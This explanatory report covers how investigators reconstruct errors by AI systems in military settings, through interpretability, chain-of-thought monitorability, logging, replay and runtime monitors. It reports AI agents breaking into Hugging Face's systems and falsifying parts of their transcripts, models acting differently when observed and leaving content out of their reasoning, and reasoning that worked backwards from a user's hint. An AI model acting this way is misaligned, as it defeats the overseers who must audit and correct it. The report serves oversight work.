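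Lindsey and colleagues point out several gaps in this explanation. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the proposed mechanism suggests it should have. The changes needed to affect the answers were also very large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism. The proposed mechanism does not explain why weak "known answer" features were sufficient in Karpathy's case, or why the model gave that title rather than that of another famous paper.

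*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando), a separate study of Google's Gemma models, broadly supports this account. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the activations that distinguish known from unknown names. Steering the model along these directions made it refuse questions about known people or invent details about unknown ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training had adapted an existing mechanism. The study also found features, apparently related to uncertainty, that predicted wrong answers.

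A model can also make an error by taking a word in the wrong sense. Given the words "I am at a concert. I see a bass. Is it a fish?", the model Olmo 2 answered yes. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) tracks the model's confidence from layer to layer to find where the wrong meaning took over. In an intelligence report, a code name that is also an ordinary word could cause a similar error, regardless of how familiar the name is.

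### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model computed. The researchers built the method, picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the success rate could be quite different for errors in long military documents. It is probably lower, because most of the published prompts are only a sentence or two long.

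*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains one fragment of the output. At three hours per graph, understanding all the graphs for a one-page summary of 400 fragments would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. An investigator would not need all of them, because the false claim may depend on a handful of fragments, such as the name of the cargo. But the input might be dozens of pages long, and longer inputs produce larger graphs.

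The open-source package *circuit-tracer* now automates part of this work. It computes the whole graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change features to test a hypothesis. It needs transcoders already trained for the model being studied. People still have to decide what the features mean and which belong together.

An investigator can sometimes find the cause of an error without the graph. In a case on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model told that it was a preschool student declined to give the square root of 27 and offered to play with blocks instead. Without this instruction, it answered correctly. The graph showed a path from "preschool student" to playing the part of a child, which strengthened the features for "I don't know". This path is interesting to a researcher, but an investigator would have found the cause quickly by removing the instruction and running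 the model again.

### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Two of the leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for practical problems on which it could measure progress. They also warn that most existing techniques struggle with large models that work through long tasks in complex environments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long hoped to break models down into parts and describe how the parts fit together, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

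This may be good news for investigators. One of the Anthropic team's new priorities is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation led to the decision. An investigator can answer these questions without a complete account of the network.

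The newer tools are also less ambitious. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a language model represents at a middle layer. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each activation changes, and averages this table over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

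Investigators do not yet use even these modest tools, judging by one of the year's best-documented incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the inquiry, that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer could either. Henry's conclusion that the model looked unreadable only because nobody had read it goes a little far, since Henry also concedes that the tools for such a case are still new.

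The cases above are laboratory studies of commercial and research language models, and none examines a model as an armed force had deployed it. A drone's classifier also has layers of activations, so probes, patching and autoencoders can work on it in principle, but the Karpathy case doesn't show how well they would explain the lorry error. Tracing also requires the weights, which companies usually keep private for commercial models. To trace a Maven summary that Claude wrote in January, a military investigator would probably have to ask Anthropic for help, months after the Pentagon had stopped using its models.

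### A model's own account of its reasons

When an analyst asks a language model why it named a certain cargo, the model generates its reply as it did the original answer, one fragment of text at a time. It can draw on activations from the earlier text, so a true account is possible. But training mainly rewards replies that people find convincing or correct, and rarely involves checking a stated reason against the activations that produced the answer.

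For example, according to Anthropic, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives the correct answer, but Claude had not used it.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought, deserves more trust. The model computes the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, though it can still mislead. In another of the 2025 experiments, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by five gave 4. The real cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3 after rounding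 down. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

A reader of this reasoning would see three orderly steps and no mention of the user's influence. Similarly, an officer in a headquarters might ask for an assessment of a vehicle and add that it is probably a launcher. An investigator could detect the influence by running the same request without the remark. If the assessment changes, the remark was a cause, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

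### Visible reasoning in 2026

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several laboratories and institutes, still saw visible reasoning as an opportunity. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they recommended monitoring it, but warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request, which makes it harder for them to hide something there.

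In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, predicted that oversight would become harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which made that forecast, drew on 25 expert interviews and counted the investigation of incidents as part of oversight, alongside audits and monitoring. The institute's follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that by December many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

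One of these properties is the model's need to write its reasoning down. If a problem is too long for a model to solve without intermediate notes, the notes have to contain at least some of its actual reasoning. AISI therefore measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

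Nobody has a similar scale for judging a vehicle or reconciling two intelligence reports, and a model that is good at mathematics without writing out the steps may be worse at these tasks. Still, many such judgements take a trained analyst well under 40 minutes. An investigator can no longer assume that a model had to write down the reasoning behind its conclusion.

AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they rarely managed it throughout a text of tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

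Some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation, so a re-enactment of an incident that looks like a test could produce different reasoning, or a different decision, from the original. In 96 per cent of runs in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. The safest course is to repeat the recorded input exactly, without mentioning an investigation.

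OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of this decline. To estimate how informative a model's written reasoning is, it measured how much the model can do without that reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training and some changes to the network's design improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text produced by other models, could increase their control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

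"Better basic training" here means lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning, and calls on laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. The evidence is a correlation, but it is worrying because lowering perplexity is the main aim of basic training, and developers are unlikely to give that up for more readable reasoning.

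Further training may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This raises the mutual information between the two, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The added stage helped all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without such damage.

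This would help someone who wants a warning before a model acts, but it is less certain to help an investigator. In the cosine example, anyone who reads the false arithmetic "five times 0.8" can predict that the model will answer 4, but cannot tell that the number came from the user. Training of this kind could make a model's reasoning a better predictor of its output without making it a more faithful explanation.

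Transcripts can also be unreliable because agents can falsify them. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it found were small, but METR could not rule out better falsifications that it had missed.

### Questions an investigator can answer today

In the lorry case, an engineer with the classifier's weights and enough labelled frames could find out fairly quickly whether a middle layer registered the glare, and patching could show whether that layer's response affected the launcher score. Editing the picture is an easier way to test whether the tarpaulin caused the label. Internal methods are more useful when an edit would have the same result under two explanations. For example, removing the tarpaulin lowers the score whether the network reacted to a tube-like shape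 or only to a bright patch. If the activations contain a separate feature for tubes, and suppressing it removes the "launcher" label, the shape was probably responsible.

When an intelligence summary contains an invented claim, it is most useful to find out whether the model had any source for it. Checking the input documents often settles this without examining the network. If the claim appears in none of them, an engineer with a suitable transcoder could look for the pattern in the Karpathy case and test whether suppressing the "known answer" features makes the model decline to answer. If it does, that would be good evidence that a familiar name triggered a guess. Published results suggest that most such attempts will fail, so an investigator should not promise a court or a commander an answer.

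The model's own account is best treated as a lead to test. If the model attributes its assessment to the third paragraph of a report, the investigator can delete that paragraph and run the request again, several times if the output varies randomly between runs. If the assessment stays the same, the paragraph was at least not necessary for it. If it changes, the model's account was right on this point, though other parts of the input may have mattered as much.

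## What has to be recorded for an error to be reconstructed

An investigator who wants to edit the tarpaulin out of the picture, or delete a paragraph and rerun the request, needs the original input and the same version of the network. Even excellent recordings may not settle every question. When the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system, which contained no neural network, saved its radar tracks on magnetic tape. The inquiry had excellent recorded data but still left one of its main questions open.

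### The tapes from the Vincennes

The crew's report that day described an F-14 fighter descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Specialists at a naval laboratory in Virginia examined the tapes and found that the airliner had climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet.

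The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recorded altitudes with what crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
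| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The team traced one memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. The data also suggested why the crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The airliner only ever sent a civilian identification code, but the operator who checked such codes had left his equipment set to receive signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The code he attributed to the airliner could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

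The investigators never established why crew members reported that the aircraft was descending. The most insistent reports came from a petty officer whose console should have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty's team suggested that stress had made him distort the data to fit an attack he expected, or that he had mistaken the shrinking distance to the ship for altitude. Crowe, who reviewed the findings, conceded that the inquiry had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

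Part of the record was missing. Specialists could not extract the data from the Aegis display system, so nobody could determine what the captain and his two closest advisers had done at their consoles. No other ship had tapes, and the investigators had neither the wreckage nor the airliner's own recorder. They relied largely on testimony for what people said to one another inside the ship.

The display data is missing, but a recording of every screen might have settled whether crew members asked about the airliner's old track number, 4474, instead of its new one, 4131. *Machine Failing* attributes this theory to research by Captain Kristen Dotterway, and the official timeline is consistent with it. At 06:52, two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Fogarty's team had ruled out that two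 aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number.

### What a log must contain

The tapes were enough to establish the airliner's altitude, but an investigator needs more kinds of recorded data to reconstruct an error in a networked system with a neural component.

| Entry | In the lorry's case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The camera's frame, settings and position | Did glare or a fault spoil the picture? |
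| Preprocessing | The cropping and scaling, and the exact numbers the network received | Did software remove or distort something important? |
| Model version and configuration | A fingerprint of the weights file, the software version and the alarm threshold | Which network produced the output, and can an engineer run it again? |
| Outputs and confidences | The scores for every category, including "lorry" | How close was the network to the right answer? |
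| Retrieved documents | The database entry for the yard, as it read at that moment | Did old or false information support the label? |
| What the screen showed | A recording of the display | Did the operator see what the network had produced? |
| Human actions | Evidence opened, labels accepted, orders and spoken warnings | Who knew what, and when? |
| Synchronised time | One clock for all of the above, or the known differences between clocks | In what order did things happen? |

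The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program computes from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, but a file name can stay the same through several updates.

A one-second difference between the camera's clock and the display's could lead an investigator to match a label with the wrong vehicle, because a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels 17 metres in that time. Fogarty's team had to estimate the times of some events and warned that the sequence in their timeline might not be exactly right. In a system such as Maven, where the entries come from several organisations' computers, each frame, label and order also needs a shared identifier.

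Designers have to decide most of what to record before any error occurs. The law of war gives them little guidance because it does not specify which evidence an investigation must collect, as an article in the online law journal Just Security points out.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Larger aircraft have had flight data recorders since 1958. On modern aircraft, these store more than 1,000 quantities, including control movements, autopilot settings and the state of components. Road vehicles have event data recorders, which usually save a few measurements, such as speed and braking, from the seconds around a crash. Both store measurements rather than images, which keeps the records small but would leave an investigator without the image that a classifier had mislabelled.

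Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box*. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that work among people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making software but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft standard has fields for camera frames, text commands and replies, and a "robot decision code and reason".

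Nearly all of these fields are optional. In the operational records, the draft requires only the robot's time and a checksum, a number used to detect accidental damage to the data. It has no dedicated field for the version of a network's weights or for the network's confidences, although manufacturers can add their own fields. A robot could therefore meet the standard without recording most of the entries in the table above.

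Aviation also limits what people may do with the records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that investigators of major air accidents collect information only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. This encourages people to be frank. An armed force cannot simply copy the arrangement, because it may also have to find out whether someone broke the law. But if operators expect a log of their every action to be used mainly as evidence against them, they have a reason to evade it.

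### Why a replay can give a different answer

With a complete log, an engineer can try to replay the error by running the recorded input through the same version of the system. If the system outputs the label "launcher, 0.94" again, the engineer can go on to the tests described earlier. The log doesn't need to include the network's activations, because the replay computes them again.

The simplest obstacle is a missing input, because the system discarded each frame after processing it. The model may be gone too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help track changes. An investigator can use a saved fingerprint to detect that the system has changed since the error, but not to restore the old version. The contract would have to require the company to keep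 retired versions in working order.

A language model may write different text even when the input and weights are the same. One reason is that the software usually picks each fragment of text at random, by design, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. An engineer can repeat those random choices only if the log contains the seed, which is the number that started them. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable fragment, so in theory the same prompt always leads to the same text.

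In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at zero temperature. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

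The cause is limited precision, as with the Patriot's clock. Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Such differences can change which fragment the model chooses when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. After such a switch, the two texts can differ more and more, because the model computes each new fragment from everything before it.

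Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of the many parallel threads on a graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, since a processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. The lab attributes the change to batching instead. A server groups requests from several users into a batch to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also accepts this account.

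The dispute matters to investigators because they could do little afterwards if thread timing were the cause, but they can re-create a batch if the log contains its size at each step. The newest measurements favour batching as the cause. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small language model choose the next fragment 32,640 times, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19 per cent, all of them where the two leading scores were nearly equal. Running the texts alone a second time changed none of the choices.

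Batching changes few individual choices, but a long answer contains many. In the same study, 53.8 per cent of complete answers to mathematics problems differed somewhere when the model worked on them in a batch rather than alone. Training the model to favour its first choice more strongly lowered this to 38.1 per cent but made the model somewhat less accurate. An acceptance test could also miss the problem by chance. On one model, batching had no effect with texts of 512 fragments, but with 384 fragments, batches of 8 or 16 altered more than half of the gaps between the two leading scores.

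Using different hardware in the investigator's laboratory can have a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at zero temperature on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Even a server that handles one request at a time may give different answers to the same request, because many servers store the results of processing the start of a text and reuse them when another text starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse can change an answer.

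Engineers can prevent most of these differences, but the methods require more time, memory or computing. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of additions the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but in a separate speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for a similar mode in a widely used model server. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed all the changes but took about twice the memory and computing. A headquarters that uses a language model to summarise intelligence could probably accept a delay of a third. These demands would matter more on a munition, where time and power are scarce, but batch size does not vary on a processor that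 always handles one frame at a time.

The lorry's label would probably stay the same despite small rounding differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities computed by language models hardly vary when they are close to 0 or 1, and vary most between 0.2 and 0.8. If a classifier behaves similarly, a confidence of 0.94 should be almost the same on another machine, while a vehicle classified with a confidence of 0.51 could change category.

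When an exact replay is impossible, the investigator can repeat the request many times and count how often the recorded wording appears. Suppose the recorded text was one of the eight with "New York City". A single replay would almost certainly give "Queens", and the investigator might conclude that someone had altered the log. The investigator would need 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the recorded wording even once. A quicker check is to feed the recorded text back into the model and read off the probability of each fragment. If the disputed word was nearly as probable as the model's top choice, rounding could easily have produced it.

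### How much to keep

Video takes up most of the space. An uncompressed colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels needs three bytes per pixel, so 30 frames a second produce

1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 187 million bytes a second

Saving full-size frames from one camera takes 672 gigabytes an hour, or about 16 terabytes a day. If the classifier first shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, saving only the shrunken frames takes 16 gigabytes an hour. An engineer could rerun the network on these frames to reproduce the label, but could not check whether the shrinking had made a rolled tarpaulin look like a tube.

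Ordinary video compression saves far more space. A stream of 8 megabits a second fills only 3.6 gigabytes an hour. But it discards fine detail that people hardly notice and that a network may have reacted to. If an enemy had painted a faint pattern on a vehicle to fool the classifier, the compressed recording might lack the pattern, and the replay would then give the correct label. If the classifier already works on compressed video, as it might when a drone sends its pictures to a ground station, the log only has to keep the stream exactly as it arrived.

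Another way to save space is to overwrite the oldest records, as in the draft standard for robots, and to keep a stretch permanently when a specified event triggers it. Two terabytes would hold about the most recent three hours of uncompressed video. A strike is an obvious trigger, and so is an operator's decision to reject a label. But nothing triggers permanent storage when the classifier overlooks a real launcher and nobody notices. Saving one randomly chosen minute of every hour would add only 11 gigabytes an hour and would give investigators ordinary footage, including correct labels, to compare with the failures.

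A munition that destroys itself also destroys its recorder, so it has to transmit its data before impact. A radio link of 1 megabit a second carries 125,000 bytes each second, less than one uncompressed color frame of 224 by 224 pixels. Compression would help, but some munitions rely on their own network because they have lost the link. For those, the last surviving entry may record the moment the network took over. Investigators would then have to work from the target picture the operator sent, footage from other aircraft, and tests of an identical munition on similar scenes.

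### Keeping the record safe and honest

An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could learn from its log where it flew, what it recognised and what it missed. Designers can reduce the risk by giving the drone a key that only encrypts, while the key for reading the log stays at base. Having the log erase itself on capture is safer still, but this also destroys the evidence unless a copy has already reached the base.

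Secrecy can also keep outside experts from using an intact record. The public version of Fogarty's report has blanks in place of names, most of the rules of engagement and many timeline entries, so an outside expert cannot repeat the analysis from it. With a neural network, the weights and the sensor footage are likely to be secret too, so an independent replay would require investigators with clearance and access to the hardware.

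The checksums in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes, since anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum. A hash chain gives better protection. Each record includes a cryptographic hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the value in record 501, and to hide this they would have to recompute every later hash. If the unit regularly sends the latest hash to an outside office, investigators can detect the recomputation too. They still cannot tell whether a record was true when the system wrote it, or whether someone had switched the recorder off. AI agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026, which is a reason to keep the recorder beyond the control of the system it records. A one-way connection between the two would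 help to do this.

### Where the data came from

A log may contain the database entry that listed the lorry's yard as a launcher depot but not explain why the entry was there. To find out, an investigator needs the entry's provenance: who observed the launchers, how and when, and who has changed or confirmed the entry since. The date of the observation is easily confused with the date of the last edit, so a three-year-old observation can look recent if a clerk corrected the spelling of the yard's name yesterday. The classifier's training pictures need similar records, including who labelled them and the terrain and weather in which they were taken.

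The crew of the Vincennes lacked this kind of information. At about 06:50, after one operator announced a military identification code, someone attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's track on the ship's large shared display. The display did not show altitude, and the label did not indicate that it was based on a momentary reading, so people who saw the label could easily take it for an established fact.

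Software that writes reports can multiply such errors. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the yard is a depot, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the yard is a depot as if it is not. The probability rises to 80 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 94 per cent. But if a language model wrote the second report from the first, the probability should stay at 80 per cent. The analyst can tell the difference only if the second report lists its sources.

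A machine-written report needs a lasting mark that a machine wrote it. It also needs a record of the model version, the full request, the documents the software retrieved, and the name of anyone who edited or approved the text. Links from each claim to a passage in a document make checking faster, but they do not prove that the model drew the claim from that passage.

### What a log leaves unexplained

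According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an investigator with a recording of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning could discover exactly why it had made an incorrect decision. This is plausible if the reasoning consists of rules that people wrote, but the internal states of a neural network are activations, and even a complete recording of them would not identify the tarpaulin as the cause.

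Fogarty's team faced a similar gap with a human being. They knew what altitude the petty officer's console should have shown and had testimony about what he reported, but could not determine how he got from one to the other. They could not put him through the same seven minutes again with one detail changed. An engineer with a good log can repeat a run of the lorry's classifier in this way as often as necessary.

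## Monitors that check the network while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a network's inputs, outputs or behaviour during operation. It could warn the operator of the lorry error before the strike, whereas a log lets an engineer study the error afterwards. If the system stores the warning, the investigator can also use it as a first lead. The simplest monitors compare the classifier's confidence with a threshold, and the most drastic take control of the aircraft.

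### Confidence and the Air Force test

A confidence monitor withholds any label whose confidence falls below a chosen level, such as 0.8. This works only if the network is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. A US Air Force test from 2021 is a well-known case of poor calibration.

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, publicly described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather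 than the algorithm.

Military Times repeated the figures in March 2026 as a result from "real conditions", but the original report describes only a test with a second sensor. The program was experimental and is now five years old, so its accuracy does not show how accurate the systems in service today are.

To measure calibration, an engineer sorts labelled outputs into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

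calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of outputs in group g and N is the total number of outputs. If 90 per cent was the Air Force program's average confidence, its calibration error was at least 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, however the outputs are grouped. A classifier with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. For example, a classifier that gives every vehicle a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

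Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing the lorry's scores of 4.1 and 1.35 by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.80, but "launcher" still has the highest score. Engineers choose the constant using labelled pictures, so the correction is reliable only for similar pictures. If the Air Force's engineers had used only oblique views, they might have found no overconfidence to correct.

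### Inputs unlike the training data

The view from above was an out-of-distribution input for the Air Force program, meaning it was unlike the program's training data. A detector of such inputs can examine either the picture itself or the network's activations. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tests an activation-based detector on networks that recognise vehicles in radar images. Most of the researchers were from US Navy and Air Force laboratories.

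To set up the detector, an engineer runs a collection of reference images through the network and stores the activations φ(x) of the last hidden layer, which had 256 numbers per image in this study. Dividing them by their total length leaves only their direction, z. The software then measures how far each reference image is from its k-th nearest neighbour and sets a threshold T that only 1 per cent of these distances exceed. For each new image x, it computes

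z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest reference direction. It raises an alarm if d(x) is greater than T.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections illustrates this. Suppose every reference vehicle is either long, like (0.8, 1), or short, like (0.8, 0.1). Their activations are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.7), so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A vehicle of medium length at (0.8, 0.5) has activations (0.3, 0.3) and direction (0.71, 0.71). Its nearest neighbour is 0.77 away, so the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is justified, because no reference vehicle activated both neurons. But unlike activation patching, it does not show which neuron produced the "launcher" label.

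The detector can also miss a cause. If glare raises the long vehicle's brightness from 0.8 to 0.9, the launcher score rises from 1.6 to 1.8. The activations change from (0.8, 0) to (0.9, 0), but their direction stays the same, so d(x) is zero and the detector raises no alarm. Because the detector depends on the network's own activations, it can miss differences that those activations don't capture.

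Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights, on simulated radar images with added noise. They examined four of these networks, A to D, more closely. The table shows some of the results with k = 1.

| Network | Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Real, from a steeper angle than in training | 88% | 26% |
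| D | Real, from a steeper angle than in training | 96% | 81% |
| B | Simulated, without the added noise | 92% | 91% |
| A | Real, from about the training angle | 30% | 69% |

The detector flagged nearly all the steep-angle images for both networks A and D, but D was right about three times as often, so an alarm was a stronger sign of an error for A than for D. The exact percentages are uncertain because the steep-angle set had only 114 images of two types of vehicle. In the last row, more than half of network A's 417 errors were on images that the detector had not flagged, so the lack of an alarm was not reassuring either. The detector worked perfectly only on inputs unrelated to the task, flagging all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise.

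An alarm that an input was unlike the training data is thus a reason to distrust the output, but it does not establish what caused that output. The network might have given the same wrong label to a familiar image, or the right label to this one. An investigator can use the alarm to choose what to test. If the detector flags the lorry's frame, the engineer can look at the nearest reference images, guess what makes the frame different, and test that guess by editing the picture.

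### Second sensors and second models

Another way to catch errors is to compare two classifiers and raise an alarm when they disagree. Suppose each is wrong on 5 per cent of frames. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25 per cent. But suppose glare affects 5 per cent of frames and raises each classifier's error rate to 62 per cent, while the rate in other frames is 2 per cent. Each is still wrong on 5 per cent overall, but both are now wrong together on

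0.05 × 0.62² + 0.95 × 0.02² ≈ 2 per cent

of frames, about eight times as often. With only two categories, two wrong classifiers always agree, so none of these errors raises an alarm.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, also warn that a hard input is likely to make both channels of a redundant system fail. The problem is older than neural networks. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

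For the lorry, a radar or thermal camera would be a better check than a second classifier on the same video, because glare on the drone's lens would not affect either sensor. Disagreement between the two channels would show that at least one was wrong, but not which one. Networks that use different sensors can still fail together if their developers trained them on the same narrow selection of vehicles.

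A second model that learns from the first is a weaker check. *Using AI to Increase Trust in AI* (Russell, Green and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from a US defence contractor, proposes training an "observer" to copy an aircraft network's behaviour in a form that is easier to interpret. The observer might reveal that the network was behaving unusually. But the more closely it copies the network, the more of the network's mistakes it will repeat, so agreement between the two is little evidence about the target.

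### Physical and geographic rules

Some outputs are impossible or implausible whatever the picture shows. If each pixel covers 0.2 metres of ground and the box around a supposed launcher is 35 pixels long, the vehicle is 7 metres long. A program can reject the label if all launchers of that type are at least 11 metres long. Other programs compare successive frames and flag a vehicle that disappears for a moment or changes from lorry to launcher and back.

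Rules can also define the conditions under which a network may operate, which aviation engineers call its operational design domain. For a network that finds runways during landing, the conditions might include a distance to the runway of no more than three nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The aircraft can check both with its own navigation sensors.

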